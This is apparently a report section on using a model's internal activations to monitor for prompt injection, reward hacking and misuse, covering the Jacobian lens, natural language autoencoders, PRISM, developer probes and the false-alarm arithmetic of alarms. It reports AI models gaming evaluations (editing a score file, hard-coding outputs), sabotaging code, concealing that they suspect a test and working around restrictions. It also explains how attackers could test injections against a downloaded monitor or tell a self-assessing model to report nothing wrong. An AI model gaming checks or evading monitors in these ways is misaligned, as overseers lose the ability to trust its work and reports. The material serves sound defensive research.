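Another approach is to translate activations into words without training on attacks, and let a person or another model judge the result. The Jacobian lens does this with single words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduces it, applies the following procedure to several Claude models:

1. Run the model on 1,000 ordinary prompts. At each layer ℓ, compute how a tiny change to a token's activation would change the final-layer vectors of that token and all later ones.
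2. Average these effects over tokens and prompts to get one matrix per layer, J.
3. Multiply a new activation h by J, then apply the model's usual output step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

lens(h) = softmax(W · normalise(J h))

4. Read the tokens with the highest scores.

Here W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final vector into scores for the next token. An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly, without J, and works less well in earlier layers. The averaging picks out words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, in many contexts, rather than the next word in the current context.

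Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives examples of both prompt injection and reward hacking. When Claude read search results that contained a prompt injection, the lens showed "injection" and "fake", although Claude had not written either word. When Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. When a model trained to sabotage code began its reply to an ordinary request, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud".

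The same readout gave relevant words for an injection, a reward hack and a planted goal, which no attack-specific probe has done. But these are single examples, without rates of missed attacks or false alarms. Detection performance has been measured only for versions that add a trained classifier, which needs attack labels that the readout alone does not. With such a classifier, Gupta and Tembey got overall AUROCs of 0.811 and 0.711 for injections on two models.

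Jiang and colleagues did better on reward hacking. They trained a classifier on the lens scores of frequent words, and it kept 48 of them, such as "hardcoded" and "expected". They later trained models with reinforcement learning, and the classifier scored 0.990 on those models' passing solutions. Most of the original hacks named the shortcut in a comment, so the lens scores could have simply reflected the wording of the code. But the classifier still scored 0.969 on solutions that contained none of eight telltale words or phrases. Its confidence was lower on the 109 hacks (of 963) missed by the detectors used as training penalties, so it may not add much alongside those detectors.

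The lens only ranks words, so its output can't contain a made-up story. But it always returns a ranking, and a reader who already suspects an attack can pick out the word that fits. "Fake", for example, appeared for manipulated search results, sabotaged code, and a staged blackmail scenario that Claude seemed to have recognised as a test, so an operator who saw the word could not tell which of these was happening. The lens also misses ideas that take more than one token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

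Anthropic has good evidence that the patterns the lens displays as words can affect what a model does. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8, and the lens showed "spider". Replacing the "spider" pattern with "ant" changed the answer to 6. There is no comparable test of whether the "injection" pattern helps Claude resist an injection.

### Sentences from natural language autoencoders

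A natural language autoencoder produces descriptions instead of single words. One network turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM*). It resembles a sparse autoencoder with sentences in place of features. If the text leaves out something important, the second network should rebuild the activation less accurately, so training favours informative descriptions and needs no labelled attacks.

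The weakness of this training is that it rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation rather than for being true. A description could name the right topic but include a false detail that barely worsens the reconstruction, or include the user's main request but omit an injected one. Anthropic's activation verbalizer has the same risk.

Gressel and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, so there is no figure to compare with the other methods in this section. The closest result is the medical test in *What the model knows but does not say*, where descriptions of Gemma-3's internal state exposed nearly every manipulation. That test covered a narrow kind of injection, and its high detection rate doesn't show that the rest of each description was accurate.

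### Listing the instructions a model holds

PRISM aims to list all the instructions that are active in the model. If a user asks for a summary of an email and the email contains a command to recommend a product, the list should include both instructions. An operator could then look for instructions that the user didn't give.

The method takes the activations at layer 16 of Qwen3.5-9B for the last 128 tokens of its response. A small trained network converts them into the form of input tokens and feeds them to a second copy of the model, which has some extra trained weights and writes the list. The second copy never receives the prompt or the response as text. It needs little extra memory because it shares most of its weights with the first, but writing a list takes far more computation than running a linear probe.

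Training started with about 280,000 ordinary requests and their correct lists. Reinforcement learning then improved the lists, using a language model as judge and the reward

reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination − length penalty

Coverage is the share of real instructions that the list recovers, and hallucination is the share of listed items with no support. If five instructions are active and PRISM lists four of them plus one unsupported item, coverage is 0.8 and hallucination is 0.2, so the reward is 0.8 − 0.08 = 0.72. The length penalty applies only when a list is far too long or too short. Gressel and colleagues gave unsupported items less weight than missing ones because an auditor can see only the unsupported ones.

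The training data contained no injections or hidden objectives, so tests on them measure transfer from ordinary requests to attacks. Each test set had 250 prompts. The two baselines were GPT-5.5, which made a list from the response text alone, and Activation Oracles, an earlier method that answers questions about activations and was given the same ones as PRISM.

| Method | Injected instructions recovered | Hidden objectives recovered | Invented items on injection prompts |
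|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, response only | 53.6% | 55.6% | 0.0% |
| Activation Oracles | 46.0% | 43.6% | 1.5% |
| PRISM before reinforcement learning | 52.0% | 82.4% | 8.6% |
| PRISM | 65.2% | 82.8% | 2.5% |

PRISM recovered more than the other methods, but it still missed about a third of the injected instructions. The comparison with GPT-5.5 also favors PRISM more than a real deployment would, because GPT-5.5 couldn't see the prompt. A text monitor can normally read the prompt, which contains the full injection.

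If 2.5% of items are invented and errors are independent, a list of six would contain at least one invented item about 14% of the time. The true risk may be higher, because the judge accepted any item with support in the prompt or the response. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that, under this standard, the judge may have accepted plausible guesses about why the model answered as it did.

The PRISM paper describes the recovered instructions as those steering the model, but its test doesn't establish this. The correct lists of instructions came from the prompts, so recovering an injected instruction shows that the activations carried information about it, but the model may not have been following it. PRISM also works from a finished response, so it could hold back a tool call but can't warn before the model starts to write, as an exposure probe can.

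The experiments used one model and prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens, much shorter than a typical agent's history. They did not cover reward hacking. The hidden objectives are the closest case, but the prompt stated those covert goals. A coding agent that deletes a failing test may have had no instruction to do so, so it isn't clear what a correct list would contain.

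## What do developers run, and how many false alarms would it raise?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all described monitors that read activations. Google's and Anthropic's mainly look for users who want dangerous help. OpenAI's looks for agents that overstep their authority, which is closer to prompt injection and reward hacking.

### Probes for harmful requests

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that run in the public versions of Gemini. The experiments in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the probes read only the user's input.

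Long inputs were the main difficulty. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so an attacker can bury one harmful request in a huge amount of harmless code. The request then barely changes the average token score, as can happen with a one-line hack in a long file.

Taking the highest scores instead solves that problem but can cause false alarms on long harmless prompts, which contain hundreds of thousands of tokens that could each score high by accident. As a compromise, Google DeepMind selected a probe that computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The table compares it with other probes, all trained only on short prompts, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a judge.

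| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe (learned weights) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax (highest scores) | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Ten-token stretches (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The disguised attacks are short requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro embedded in stories. The selected probe missed over 40% of them, so solving the length problem did little to help it detect disguised attacks.

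A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted judge, so combining the two is practical. Google DeepMind's cascade lets prompts with low probe scores through, treats those with high scores as attacks, and sends only the rest to the judge. Sending about 8% of prompts to the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare.

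Anthropic first used classifiers separate from the model, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines a small external classifier with a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to catch conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, the pair could resist attacks better than the small classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute.

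### Monitoring what an agent does

OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, after a security incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face and early signs that its GPT-6 Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The system in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) works in stages:

1. Activation classifiers run on every token the model generates.
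2. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which use more compute at each stage. They examine the agent's actions and reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. Unless those teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

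OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. Most of that presumably goes to the investigators, since a probe adds so little compute. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that misalignment monitoring was later extended to all external use of Astra with tools. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes activation probes as "layer 0", followed by three layers of automated review and then a human response.

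The August list of targets names neither prompt injection nor reward hacking. It would cover an agent that steals data because of an injection, but it might not cover a coding agent that hard-codes the expected outputs, since that doesn't require breaking into anything. The same document treats reward hacking mainly as something to reduce through better training. Anthropic has used SAE features to search samples of training transcripts for reward hacking, which is different from running an alarm on live agents. Developers don't publish everything they run, so some may use probes for either problem without having described them publicly.

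Anthropic also has live monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are becoming more important because models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information.

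One such tool, the natural language autoencoder, revealed cases during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues checked those findings with independent methods in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Auditors have time for such checks, but there may not be enough time when a monitor has to stop an agent before its next action.

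### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a company's agents receive a million tool results, and 100 of them contain injections. A monitor catches 95% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the clean results:

true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.9%) are real. The same monitor would look excellent on a benchmark where half the examples are attacks.

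| Injections per million results | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

An injection rate of 100 per million may be too high for ordinary web pages. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about 10 pages per million addresses they searched. They will have missed some, though, and agents could encounter a higher rate because attackers can concentrate on the sites and inboxes that agents use.

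The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half the alarms to be real at 100 injections per million. Measuring a rate that low takes a lot of clean data, because a monitor that raises no false alarms on n clean examples could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Gupta and Tembey's test used 1,000 benign prompts, so it could not establish a rate below about 0.3%. Establishing a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean examples with no false alarms.

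A false alarm rate that is tiny per token can still be a nuisance per run. If a classifier runs on every token and has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm on each, a run of 10,000 tokens will raise at least one about 9.5% of the time. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores.

Reward hacking is often much more common than injection, so an alarm for it is more likely to be real. HackTrace's activation detector caught 92% of hacks while flagging 1% of honest runs. Agents hacked in 22% of runs when the prompt encouraged it and the tests were read-only. At that rate, about 96% of the detector's alarms would be real. Without encouragement, agents hacked in 0.9% of runs, and about 46% of alarms would be real if the detector worked equally well there.

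### Why AUROC can't settle it

AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so it gives no warning of any of this. Two monitors can also have the same AUROC and be very different to operate. Imagine two monitors that each score 0.99 on the million tool results:

- Monitor A ranks 99 of the 100 injections above every clean result, and the last one below every clean result. It can catch 99 injections without a false alarm.
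- Monitor B ranks every injection just below the top 1% of clean results. Its operator has to accept 9,999 false alarms before it catches a single injection.

Real detectors differ less dramatically, but HackTrace's activation detector caught far more hacks than the simple file features at a 1% false positive rate, even though their AUCs were almost the same. An operator needs to know what share of attacks a detector catches at a false positive rate they can accept, measured on their own traffic.

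### Adding a second check

A second check can be slow because it reads only the results that the first monitor flagged, about 1% of the traffic in the example. It might be a large language model that compares each flagged result with what the user requested. If each check takes five seconds, the average delay across all tool results is 0.05 seconds.

Suppose this check confirms 90% of the real injections it receives. The benefit then depends on how often it repeats the first monitor's mistakes:

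| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| With a second check that confirms 1% of the false alarms | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| With a second check that confirms 20% of the false alarms | 86 | 2,000 | 4% |

The second check might wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary tool results but still confirm 20% of the first monitor's false alarms, because those are the hard cases. For example, an email full of legitimate requests could fool both. Two monitors share fewer false alarms when their errors are more independent, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* found more independent errors between probes and external classifiers than between pairs of external classifiers. But that finding is about dangerous requests, and probes and text classifiers could well share more mistakes on injections.

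A second check also can't catch an injection that the first monitor missed. The operator can lower the first monitor's threshold to miss fewer injections, but this sends more traffic to the slow second check. In a cascade like Google DeepMind's, the highest-scoring inputs are flagged without a second check. If attacks are very rare, the threshold for skipping that check has to be extremely strict, or most of these flags will be false alarms.

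### What to do with an alarm

**Blocking** the flagged content does the most harm when an alarm is false, because the agent loses information it may need to finish the job. With 9,999 false alarms for every 95 real ones, blocking is worthwhile only if an average injection would do more than 105 times as much damage as a wrongly blocked result. If only one injection in ten would have succeeded, a successful one would have to do about 1,050 times as much damage. The better of the two second checks in the table reduces the ratio from 105 to about 1.2. Blocking an irreversible action, such as a bank transfer, is easier to justify than blocking every suspicious web page.

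**Asking a person** preserves the task but takes time. Reviewing the 10,094 alarms at two minutes each would take about 336 hours, or three and a half hours per injection found. With the better second check, reviewing all the remaining alarms would take about six hours.

The person who responds to an alarm may be the user. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it worked around restrictions, in one case through steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. The company then added monitoring of whole runs. The trade publication IT Brief New Zealand reported that the monitor can now pause a session and let the user decide whether the model should continue. This works best when pauses are rare, since a user who has dismissed many false alarms will probably dismiss the next alarm too. It also helps if the user can see the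 whole sequence of actions.

**Adding a warning**, as in the probe-triggered defence that Dong and colleagues tested, does little harm when the alarm is false. But some attacks succeeded despite the warning, so a warning alone is a poor safeguard for actions with severe consequences.

**Logging** interrupts nobody, but it doesn't prevent harm. It is mainly useful for finding repeated attacks and deciding which cases people should review first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prioritize cases without a probe. After each of Claude's responses, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation, and Claude returns the type of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged,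 and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages don't account for harmful conversations that both missed.

The same monitor can trigger different responses at different scores. An operator might log anything mildly suspicious, add a warning at a higher score, and require a person's approval only if the agent is also about to send money or delete files.

### When the model is closed

A company that builds an agent on a closed model can't attach its own probe. It can rely on the provider's monitoring, as Astra's customers do, but the provider decides what to monitor for. That monitoring may not cover the company's own rules for its agent, such as never emailing anyone outside the firm.

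The company can also have a separate open model read the agent's transcripts and run a probe on that model, as Dong and colleagues did to detect exposure to injections. This takes more compute than a probe on the agent itself, since the reader has to process every tool result, but an 8-billion-parameter model is small next to most agents it would monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained natural language autoencoders for popular open models, which a company could also use to describe in words what the reader's activations contain.

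The reader's activations reflect its own response to the text. They can show that a tool result contains an instruction, but they are a weaker guide to whether the closed model will obey it, because that depends on the closed model's training. Attackers who learn or guess which reader a company uses can also download it, train a similar probe, and test injections against it privately. This is harder to do with a probe inside a closed model.

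Customers can also copy self-assessment by sending the closed model a follow-up question about its own conversation. Anthropic's version needs little compute because the model has already processed the conversation. A customer's version needs similarly little only if the provider reuses that work between requests. Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment on misuse by users. An injection could defeat it, because the model giving the verdict has just read the attacker's text, which could include instructions to report that nothing is wrong.
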